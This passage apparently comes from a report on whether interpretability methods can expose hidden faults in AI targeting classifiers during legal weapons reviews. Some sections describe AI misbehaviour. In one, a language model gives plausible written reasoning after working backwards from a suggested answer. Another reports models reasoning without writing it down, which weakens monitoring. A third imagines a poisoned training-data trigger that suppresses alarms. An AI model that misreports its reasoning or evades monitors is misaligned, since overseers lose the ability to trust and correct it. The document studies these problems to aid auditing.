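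Finally, the direction may not mean what its name suggests. If the bare-ground images are also sunny and brown, *v* may stand for sunshine or brownness. One check is to sort other images by how closely their activations line up with *v*. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear them in photographs.

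Some evidence suggests that TCAV can find the cue a network relies on. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how reliably the captions matched the pictures from one network to the next. They then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also showed saliency maps of the same networks to 50 people, who identified the more important cue only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People were about as confident when wrong as when right.

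TCAV needs access to a layer's activations and gradients, but no retraining. It can test only concepts that someone has thought of, unlike methods that look for a network's features without human labels. The network may also not have learned the concept in a form that a flat boundary can pick out. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used flat boundaries to read attributes such as wing colour from an ordinary bird classifier. They got about 9 percent wrong, compared with 3 percent for networks trained to predict the attributes.

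### Models that predict concepts first

Those networks are concept bottleneck models. The first part, *g*, turns an image into scores for a list of named concepts, and the second part, *f*, computes the label from those scores alone. In a bottleneck version of the vehicle classifier, *g* might score the image for tracks, a turret and a gun barrel, and *f* might be a weighted sum that a reviewer could read in the same way as the toy model. Bare ground is not on the list, so in principle it cannot affect the label.

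Developers need training images with labels for every concept, which takes a lot of work. They can train *g* and *f* separately ("independent"), train *f* on the concept scores that *g* produces ("sequential"), or train both together ("joint") by minimising

label penalty + *λ* × concept penalty.

A small *λ* favours accurate labels over accurate concepts. Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network on photographs of 200 bird species. In a second experiment, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had its own kind of background in training and a different kind in the test.

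| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error when backgrounds change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on ordinary photographs, but did not lower it on knee X-rays. When the backgrounds were changed, the bottleneck models did clearly better than models without a bottleneck, though they still got nearly half the birds wrong.

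The background result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to the vehicle classifier. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept, so "black wing", for example, appeared against many backgrounds in training. The vehicle classifier has only two classes, and nearly all the tracked vehicles in its training images would be on bare ground. The first part of the model could then learn to report "tracks" when it detects dirt, and a farm truck in a dirt yard would raise an alarm with "tracks" as the false reason. To prevent this, developers would need images of tracked vehicles on roads and wheeled vehicles on dirt. Those images would also have helped the original classifier.

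### When people correct the concepts

A person who notices a wrong concept can overwrite it, and the model recomputes the label. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concepts with their true values, and the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Independently trained models improved the most. In one joint model with a very small *λ*, correcting the concepts made the results slightly worse, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named for.

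In that experiment the corrections were always right. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied 705 real users in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one of their two studies, people told two species of sparrow apart with 73 percent accuracy unaided, 79 percent with the model's label, 82 percent when they also had its concepts, and 83 percent when they could edit the concepts. The last two figures were significantly better than no help, but not significantly better than the label alone. About a third of those who could edit never did. The rest reached 86 percent, although they may have been more motivated. In the other study, on fraudulent emails, corrections did not improve accuracy. Bogani and colleagues think corrections help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to identify. "Tracks" might be easy to identify in a sharp image, but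 "hostile behaviour" would not be.

Testers can also use corrections, by setting "tracks" to zero and checking whether the alarm goes away. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the same idea to find models that bypass their concepts, since their outputs should change less when the concept values change.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

A bottleneck model can use information that its concepts are not supposed to contain, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a joint model gives "tracks" a score of 0.97 for a tank on dirt and 0.90 for the same tank on a road. A reviewer would read both scores as "tracks present." But if the second part of the model computes *z* = 100 × (tracks − 0.93), the tank on dirt gets a military score of 0.98 and the tank on the road gets 0.05, so the result depends on the ground, which is not on the list of concepts.

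*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a real example, in which a model's score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, and the model used that name to predict "male". Leakage like this doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary tests may miss it.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much it might matter on the standard collection of bird photographs. They trained classifiers on only the human annotations of 112 concepts, and the best identified 37.5 percent of the birds. Published bottleneck models, which supposedly rely on the same concepts, exceed 70 percent. The annotations contain many errors, so some of the gap may be legitimate visual detail missing from them. But when the researchers restricted a network to computing each concept from a patch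 of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Most of the extra information therefore seems to have come from elsewhere in the picture, although changing the network may have affected accuracy in other ways.

The concept labels were part of the problem. Developers usually give every photograph of a species the same labels, even if the bird's legs or tail are hidden. With such labels, the local network often recognised the bird's head and used it to infer the body, wings and tail. Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the relevant body part in images for a concept embedding model, a popular variant that stores a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the blurring changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases. An equivalent targeting model might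 still give "tracks" a high score when the tracks were out of sight. Before relying on a concept score, testers should cover the relevant part of the object and check that the score falls.

Rounding every concept to yes or no would close the channel in the tank example, since 0.97 and 0.90 both become 1. But rounding would not help if the model outputs "tracks" because of the dirt. It also reduces accuracy. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), yes-or-no models start well behind and improve slowly when people correct only a few concepts.

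Some newer designs may leak less. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the class, and retrain the model. High accuracy after shuffling would indicate leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of it, while a "label-free" type, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly. A reviewer should still be careful with a single leakage figure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scored almost zero for leakage only because it predicted the label directly from the image and ignored its concepts.

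*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage isn't always bad, because forcing a model to use only the listed concepts can make it much less accurate if the list is incomplete. For example, a vehicle classifier might need the shape of the hull when that is missing from the list. But the reviewer can't tell from the label whether the extra information is the hull or the dirt. A manufacturer that wants to allow leakage should have to show where the extra information comes from.

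### Comparing an image with stored examples

Prototype networks need no concept labels. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) describe ProtoPNet, which stores small patches of training images, ten for each class in their experiments. The network turns a new image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers, and compares every cell with every stored patch. If *d* is the distance between the two lists, the similarity is

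log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)),

where *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. The network keeps the highest similarity for each stored patch, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. One woodpecker, for example, had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored head and 4.4 to a stored wing. On cropped bird photographs, Chen and colleagues lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the equivalent ordinary networks, and two of their six versions did slightly better. The work had US defence funding.

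A prototype network could make the fault in the vehicle classifier easy to find. If one of the stored "military" patches shows dirt, a reviewer can find it by looking through 20 pictures. Chen and colleagues' method can automatically remove many background patches because similar patches occur in images of several classes. This would probably fail here because nearly all the dirt in the training images surrounds military vehicles, so a person has to check the patches.

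But the pictures can mislead, because the network compares lists of numbers rather than the pictures themselves. A stored patch that shows tracks might match a new image only because both are brown. Saralajew and colleagues also note that a cell deep in a network need not correspond to the same place in the image. Testers would have to alter the tracks and the ground separately to find out what the match depends on.

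There is less work of this kind on military sensors. The closest example may be *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025). Its method for recognising targets in radar images converts a network's features into components that correspond to physical points on the target that scatter the radar signal, and adds up their weighted contributions. The paper reports accurate results on four benchmark datasets. However, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, lists physically interpretable models as a goal for future research.

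### Whether a review should insist on a readable model

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A separate explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, the user doesn't know which 10 percent of cases it gets wrong.

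Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that readable models must be less accurate, and criticises a well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA's explainable AI programme, which had no data behind it and no units on its axes. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A model with three simple rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. The choice of algorithm there changed performance by at most 1 percent, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct its data and improve performance much more.

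These examples are persuasive for tables of data in which each column already means something, but a targeting model starts from pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Rudin's statement that no high-stakes application has yet needed a fully opaque model rests on experience in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, which provides little evidence about finding tanks in aerial photographs.

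Recent results suggest that the accuracy gap for images is small on familiar tasks and larger on new ones. Shi, Yan and Oikarinen (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared their concept model with CLIP, an opaque network that matches images with text. Their model was on average 3.94 percent less accurate when they adapted it to the dataset, and 9.84 percent less accurate when they did not. The second figure is more worrying for weapons, which often operate in conditions that nobody trained them for. *DINO-QPM* (2026) reports a readable classifier that outperformed opaque models on two datasets, though one of those models did worse than in its original publication. The classifier also gets its features from DINOv2, a large opaque network, so a reviewer could follow how the classifier weighs the features but not how DINOv2 extracts them from the image.

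A readable model may be worth choosing for a review even if it is less accurate. Suppose a readable vehicle classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent and an opaque one has a rate of 0.2 percent. In a district with 20,000 civilian vehicles, the readable classifier would raise about 60 false alarms and the opaque one about 40. But if the opaque classifier relies on bare ground without the reviewer knowing, and half the vehicles are on bare ground, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. On average, the readable model would cause fewer false alarms if the chance of such a fault were more than about 1 in 500. This assumes that the readable model has no such fault, or that the reviewer would find it in time. The results on leakage make that assumption doubtful for some designs, and targeted tests might also find the fault in the opaque model.

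Rudin proposes that no one should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. This rule applies only when performance is equal, so it is compatible with Kwik and Van Engers's view that performance takes priority once a system meets both minimums. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A reviewer could ask for that information now, and a manufacturer that had never tried to build an interpretable model would have to say so.

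### Visible facts and legal categories

A readable model is most useful to a lawyer if its concepts match the facts that the law makes relevant. Some of those facts are visible, such as a red cross on a roof or a white flag. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, as quoted by DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, forbids attacks on a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The Case Matrix Network's guidance on proving war crimes lists signs of surrender that a camera could record. Aircrew may waggle their aircraft's wings, and a ship's crew may lower the flag, board lifeboats or switch on the lights.

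A short concept list can misrepresent the law. If "white flag" is the only concept for surrender, the model will miss a crew in lifeboats. It will also miss soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves, whom the law protects whether or not they signal anything. A model that lowers its score for a red cross but has no concept for a hospital makes a similar mistake. The law protects a hospital because of its medical function, and the emblem only helps others recognise it.

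Other legal categories depend on facts outside the picture. Civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance sets three conditions for direct participation, which Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains in plain language. The act must be likely to harm the other side's military operations or to harm protected people or property. It must cause that harm directly, in one step. It must also be designed to support one party to the conflict against another. A photograph of a man with a rifle is not enough to tell whether any of these conditions is met. He might be about to ambush a patrol, or he might be defending his family from an unlawful attack, which would not count as direct participation.

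Lawyers also disagree about the test for direct participation. Krebsbach (2017) argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the ICRC gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns and too little to military necessity. People who label training images for a "direct participation" concept would have to follow one view or the other, and the model would reproduce it. A state that bought the model abroad could apply another country's interpretation without having chosen it.

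Military advantage is even harder to infer from an image. Destroying a bridge may offer a large advantage on the day an armoured column needs it and none a week later, although the bridge looks the same. Concept models therefore suit tanks and other objects that are military by nature much better than objects that become targets through their location or use. A farm truck carrying ammunition may be a lawful target, but a model cannot use the concept "carrying ammunition" if a tarpaulin hides the load.

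A lawyer can at least check a list of concepts without technical help. If a model raises its "combatant" score for "man of fighting age", the reviewer can object at once, because neither age nor sex makes anyone a lawful target. An opaque network might have learned the same rule without anyone noticing. But a concept with a lawful-sounding name can still be too broad. "Armed person" could include a farmer with a hunting rifle if the labellers understood it that way, so the reviewer should read their instructions and look at some of the images they labelled.

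## Reading the network's internal workings

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding out what algorithm a model implements, whereas earlier methods mostly looked for inputs or units that correlate with its behaviour. A typical claim would be that one internal unit of the invented vehicle classifier detects bare ground and adds 4 to the output *z*. If so, setting that unit to zero while the classifier classifies a farm truck in a dirt yard should lower *z* by 4.

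A reviewer who already suspects that the network relies on the ground as a cue has little need to look inside it, because photographs of trucks on dirt can test that suspicion without access to the network. Examining the internal workings is more promising for finding cues that nobody suspects. Analysts can check what each unit responds to, including units that are rarely active in the test images. A claim about a unit is also more general than a heat map, because it covers every image in which the unit is active. But the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a mechanistic explanation always relates to a particular behaviour and a particular set of examples. An explanation that analysts confirmed on the test images could still fail in the farming district.

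### Features, circuits and superposition

In this field, a feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents something, such as tracks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of the network's computation that performs a given task. In the vehicle classifier, a circuit might run from units that detect brown texture, through a unit that combines them into "bare ground", to the final score.

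Circuits are hard to read because many units seem to respond to unrelated things instead of each standing for one feature. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent tracks, bare ground and red crosses. It could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point as far away from one another as possible. All three features then affect the first unit, so an analyst cannot tell from its value alone which of them is present.

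The network can still recover the features if they seldom occur together. To measure how much "tracks" an activity pattern contains, it multiplies each number in the pattern by the matching number in the tracks direction and adds the products. For bare ground alone this gives −0.5, which the next layer can set to zero. For tracks and ground together the pattern is (0.5, 0.87), and both features measure 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore uses fewer units but causes some interference between features.

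### Replacing one internal value

In activation patching, an analyst runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Suppose the classifier processes a farm truck in a dirt yard and then the same truck on a road. Two of its units respond to the ground, and *z* is the sum of their values minus 3.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | *z* | Score |
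|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on dirt | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Truck on road | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Truck on dirt, with unit 1 from the road run | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Truck on dirt, with unit 2 from the road run | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

The ground changes *z* by 6, and patching unit 1 removes 4 of that, so unit 1 carries two thirds of the effect. With a cut-off of 0.5, patching unit 1 also stops the false alarm, but patching unit 2 does not. An analyst can map the circuit by repeating this for every unit and connection. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes software that automates the search.

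Patching can miss a real mechanism. If either of two units is enough to trigger a detection, replacing the activation of only one doesn't change the output, just as hiding a tank's tracks doesn't change the output if the gun barrel alone is enough for the network to detect the tank.

Patching can also suggest a mechanism that the network doesn't use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Makelov and colleagues found in 2024. A similar case would be a vehicle classifier that ignores the ground. Its unit *a* is 1 on dirt and 0 on a road, but has no connection to the output. Its unit *b* is 0 for every real image, although a weight of 6 connects it to *z*. Because features may be spread over several units, analysts often patch a direction instead of a single unit. If they choose the direction midway between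 *a* and *b* and copy the activity along it from the dirt run into the road run, both units become 0.5. Then *z* rises from −3 to 0, and the score from 0.05 to 0.5. The analysts would report that the classifier relies on the ground, but the score rose only because the patch activated *b*, which no real image does.

### Sparse autoencoders

To patch features that are in superposition, analysts first have to find their directions. The concept tests in the previous section need a person to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for directions without being given any names. It takes the list of activations *x* from one layer of the original network and computes

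*f* = max(0, *W*₁(*x* − *b*₂) + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

The numbers in *f* are the strengths of the candidate features, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in *x*. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are fixed offsets that the autoencoder also learns, and *x̂* is its reconstruction of *x*. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

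‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ |*f*ⱼ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, or from the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. With *λ* = 0.1, the first has a loss of 0.7 and the second a loss of 0.5, so training favours the single direction. If dirt yards often produce activity in that direction, it may be a "bare ground" feature. The penalty also slightly distorts the reconstruction, because a strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct 5.

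To test a feature, an analyst changes its strength from *f* to *f*′ and gives the rest of the network

*x*′ = *x* + *W*₂(*f*′ − *f*).

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. It keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the change in output comes from the edit alone. If an analyst fed in the edited reconstruction instead, the change in output would also include the effect of the reconstruction error.

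### Experiments on vision models

Most targeting models process images, and the study of circuits also began with images. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), one early result was a curve-detecting circuit in a large image classifier. *EXP-CAM* reports that in 2024 Rajaram and colleagues extracted the parts of vision models that recognise particular concepts, and showed that editing these parts could change predictions and make the models more robust.

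Stevens and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. In one experiment, the model labelled a photograph "blue jay". When the researchers reduced an autoencoder feature that was active on blue feathers, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another, they suppressed a "sand" feature throughout an image. The model relabelled the sandy patches as earth or water and left the rest of the scene nearly unchanged. A reviewer would like to see the same done with bare ground around a military vehicle. But Stevens and colleagues mostly present individual examples, so it is hard to say how often such edits work.

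*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) may be the closest published test to target recognition. Sharma trained a classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 percent accuracy, then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the classifier's last feature layer. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to stand for parts such as landing gear or cockpits, and took the 50 image patches that activated each most strongly. Blurring the area around the patch changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent for a random area of the same image. Suppressing the feature itself never changed the prediction.

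The eight features thus pointed to parts of the image that mattered, but none was decisive for the classifier. Sharma suggests that the evidence for each aircraft is probably spread over many features, so the others make up for the missing one. If the same is true of the vehicle classifier, an analyst could switch off a feature labelled "bare ground", see the alarm persist, and wrongly rule out the ground as a cause. Suppressing groups of related features, as Sharma proposes, would be a better test. The project was small and used hand-picked features, so the result may not hold for other networks.

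The labels are another source of error. Analysts usually name a feature by looking at the patches that activate it most, but Sharma's "landing gear" features were sometimes active on engines too. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), this way of naming can fail altogether when a feature responds to something that is not located in one patch, such as haze. In *From Input to Output* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues compared what activates each of a language model's features with what the feature does to the output. The two differed in 70.7 percent of the features for which they could describe both reliably. A reviewer who knows that a feature is active on dirt therefore still does not know whether it raises the military score.

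### Tracing a language model's steps

Some software that advises on targets may include a language model, which could read surveillance reports and write that a building is probably a command post. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed attribution graphs to trace how such a model arrives at its output. Researchers first replace parts of the network with an imitation built from sparse features. They then draw a diagram for a given prompt, in which the points are the prompt's words, the active features and the possible outputs. An arrow between two points shows how much the first contributed to the second, which is roughly the activity of the first multiplied by the strength of the link. For example, if a feature for "frequent visitors" has an activity of 2 and a link of 1.5 to a feature for "headquarters", it contributes 3 to that feature.

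Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's main study of these graphs, treats them as a source of hypotheses, which the researchers test by turning features up or down in the original model. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A reviewer who receives clear graphs should therefore ask how many unclear ones the manufacturer left out.

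### Whether written reasons match the computation

Many language models also write out their reasoning (their "chain of thought") before answering, but this text may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. In one experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the result of a calculation it could not do internally, and mentioned an answer they had supposedly worked out by hand. The model wrote plausible steps that ended at that answer, but the attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate number that would lead there.

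An officer might type into targeting software that a house is probably a weapons store and ask for an assessment. The model might agree because of the officer's suspicion but cite antennas and night-time deliveries, which would look like independent evidence.

Other experiments test a model's written reasoning without looking inside the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the reasoning probably did not produce it. The paper also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who used 445 logic puzzles and gave hints to the model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A reviewer who tested a model only with harmful hints would conclude that it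 was very open about what influenced its answers.

Researchers are also trying to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that translates the activity of each layer into words for every word the model writes. It then uses a classifier to look for points where this translation and the written reasoning differ. Such methods may become more necessary. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

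In a weapons review, it is sensible to test a model's written reasons like any other claims. If the model cites antennas, testers can delete the antennas from the report and ask the model again. They should also delete the officer's suspicion and see whether the antennas alone still lead the model to the same answer. These tests need no access to the network's internal workings, and they could show that a stated reason was false even if nobody could discover the real one.

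### Unexplained error and unstable features

Sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct a network's activity completely. Sharma's autoencoder explained 99.78 percent of the variance in the aircraft classifier's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report at most 94.1 percent for medical images.

These percentages measure how much of the activity the autoencoder reproduces, but the missing part may affect the output far more than its size suggests. Suppose one internal value typically varies by 10 around its average and has a weight of 0.1 in *z*, while another varies by 0.4 and has a weight of 10. Variance is the square of these amounts, so the second value accounts for 0.16 of a total variance of 100.16. An autoencoder that missed it would still explain about 99.84 percent of the variance, more than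 Sharma's did. Yet the second value typically moves *z* by 4, and the first by 1. A reviewer should ask how much the model's scores change when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and look separately at the cases where the scores change most.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model with the same data, changing only these weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, only 30 percent were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses. For the vehicle classifier, a "bare ground" feature might appear in one run and not the next, so its absence from a single run is weak evidence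 that the classifier doesn't use bare ground.

In experiments reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recurred between runs contributed most to reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect. Groups of unstable features also covered the same underlying directions from run to run, even though the autoencoders divided them up differently. These results are reassuring about the main features, but less so for someone looking for a rare fault, because the unstable features tended to be seldom active.

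The most damaging criticism of sparse autoencoders is that simpler tools often do the same job better. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from those in training. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, and it takes very few resources to make. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that they seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations, but that simple baselines achieved similar results. This particularly weakens the case for using them in weapons reviews, because spurious cues are what a reviewer most wants to find.

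Results on controlling models support the same conclusion. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test that steered a language model towards a chosen language. A direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, while one built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the use of autoencoder features may not explain the whole gap. They also report that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights sometimes score about as well on common measures of interpretability as those trained on real networks, the same failure that the randomisation test found in some saliency maps.

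Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons test them for the wrong purpose. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it is no help until someone has thought of bare ground. *Position* (2025), whose full title recommends using sparse autoencoders "to discover unknowns", presents discovery as their main use. Even *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, which discusses the negative results, says those results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features. This defence seems right in principle, and it suits a weapons review, in which an analyst could use an autoencoder to list possible cues and then test them with photographs. It is still unclear whether such lists are better than those an experienced engineer would produce by looking through the errors.

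### The dispute in late 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now works on specific safety problems and measures its progress on them. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, partly because it increasingly has to investigate real cases of misbehaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a long survey, says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

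Around the same time, some researchers began to argue that networks are much easier to read than the field had thought. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied much of the original evidence for superposition. One of its units responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each unit's positive and negative activity separately. Of these, about 90 percent had one main job and 2 to 4 percent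 remained unexplained.

If this is right, analysts could study the units directly and would not need an autoencoder, with its reconstruction error and unstable features. A state could also ask manufacturers to use architectures that are easier to read. Two papers from November 2026 lend some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, reports that units in language models are describable and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what units contribute to the output and reports that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

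Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and other researchers are divided. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings.

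Hilton's and Cammarata's figures count different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Someone can label a unit "brown texture" without knowing how the network combines it with thousands of others to reach a score, and Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question. Labels for individual units therefore fall far short of explaining the computation. That explanation is what matters for a weapons review, and no one seems to have produced a complete one for a targeting model.

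### How much of a model an analysis must explain

Analysts need to understand only a small part of the network to find a harmful mechanism, but inferring that none exists is much harder. The share of the model they must explain to support that inference depends on what they count.

Suppose analysts measure how much they have explained by counting outputs, and they trace the classifier's scores for 99 percent of the 3,000 civilian test images to harmless mechanisms. That leaves 30 images unexplained. The classifier that responds only to the ground would raise false alarms on only 6 of the 3,000, so all of its errors could be among those 30. Analysts would have to explain more than 99.8 percent of the outputs to be sure of examining even one error. If an enemy had tampered with the training data so that a painted symbol suppressed or raised alarms, and no test image contained the symbol, analysts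 could explain every test output and still miss the tampering.

Counting internal parts avoids this problem because the units that detect the symbol exist even when they are inactive. Suppose analysts understand 97 percent of the units, the middle of Cammarata's range for a language model, and the unexplained units are a random sample. If one unit is responsible for the fault, there is a 3 percent chance that it is unexplained. If the fault involves 20 units and the analysts must understand all of them to recognise it, their chance of success is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. However, the unexplained units are probably not a random sample. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) notes that sparse autoencoders can miss concepts that are rare in their training data, and a mechanism that has escaped ordinary testing is likely to be rare.

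The reviewer can put the question more usefully in terms of detection. Let *p* be the probability, before the analysis, that the model has a serious hidden fault, and let *d* be the chance that the analysts would find such a fault if it were there. If they find nothing, and would never report a fault that did not exist, the remaining probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, the probability of hidden reliance on the ground falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. With *d* = 0.9, it falls to 1.1 percent. In the previous section's comparison with a readable classifier, the opaque one was the better choice only if this probability was below about 1 in 500. To reach that level, the analysts would need a detection rate of about 98 percent if the reviewer started from 10 percent, or about 80 percent if the reviewer started from 1 percent.

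No fixed share of explained units or outputs is enough for every review. How much is enough depends on how likely a fault was to begin with, how much harm it could cause, and the probability *d* that the analysts would find it. Reviewers cannot infer *d* from a manufacturer's statement that it has interpreted 97 percent of a network, because the analysts might miss most faults in the part they have labelled or catch some from clues elsewhere. Reviewers can estimate *d* directly by giving the analysts models with a planted fault and counting how often they find it.

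## Measuring whether explanations reveal hidden faults

An explanation is evidence about a targeting model only if it would probably have been different for a different model. If a method produces equally reassuring heat maps for sound classifiers and for classifiers that respond to bare ground, a reassuring map gives the reviewer no reason to think a particular classifier is sound. Faithfulness tests do not show whether a method reveals such faults, because a map can accurately reflect the model and still look harmless to the reviewer.

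In a planted-fault test, organisers build a fault into some models, leave others sound, and ask auditors to tell them apart using an explanation method. The test should measure the share of faulty models that auditors flag (*d*, as in the previous section) and the share of sound models that they flag by mistake (*f*). The previous section's formula assumed that *f* was zero, which makes any real method look better than it is.

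### What a flag or a clean result is worth

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20 percent chance that the vehicle classifier has a serious hidden fault. In planted-fault tests, auditors using some explanation method caught 60 percent of the faulty models and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the sound ones. Among 1,000 classifiers like this one, the reviewer could expect the following results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
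|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 160 | 640 | 800 |
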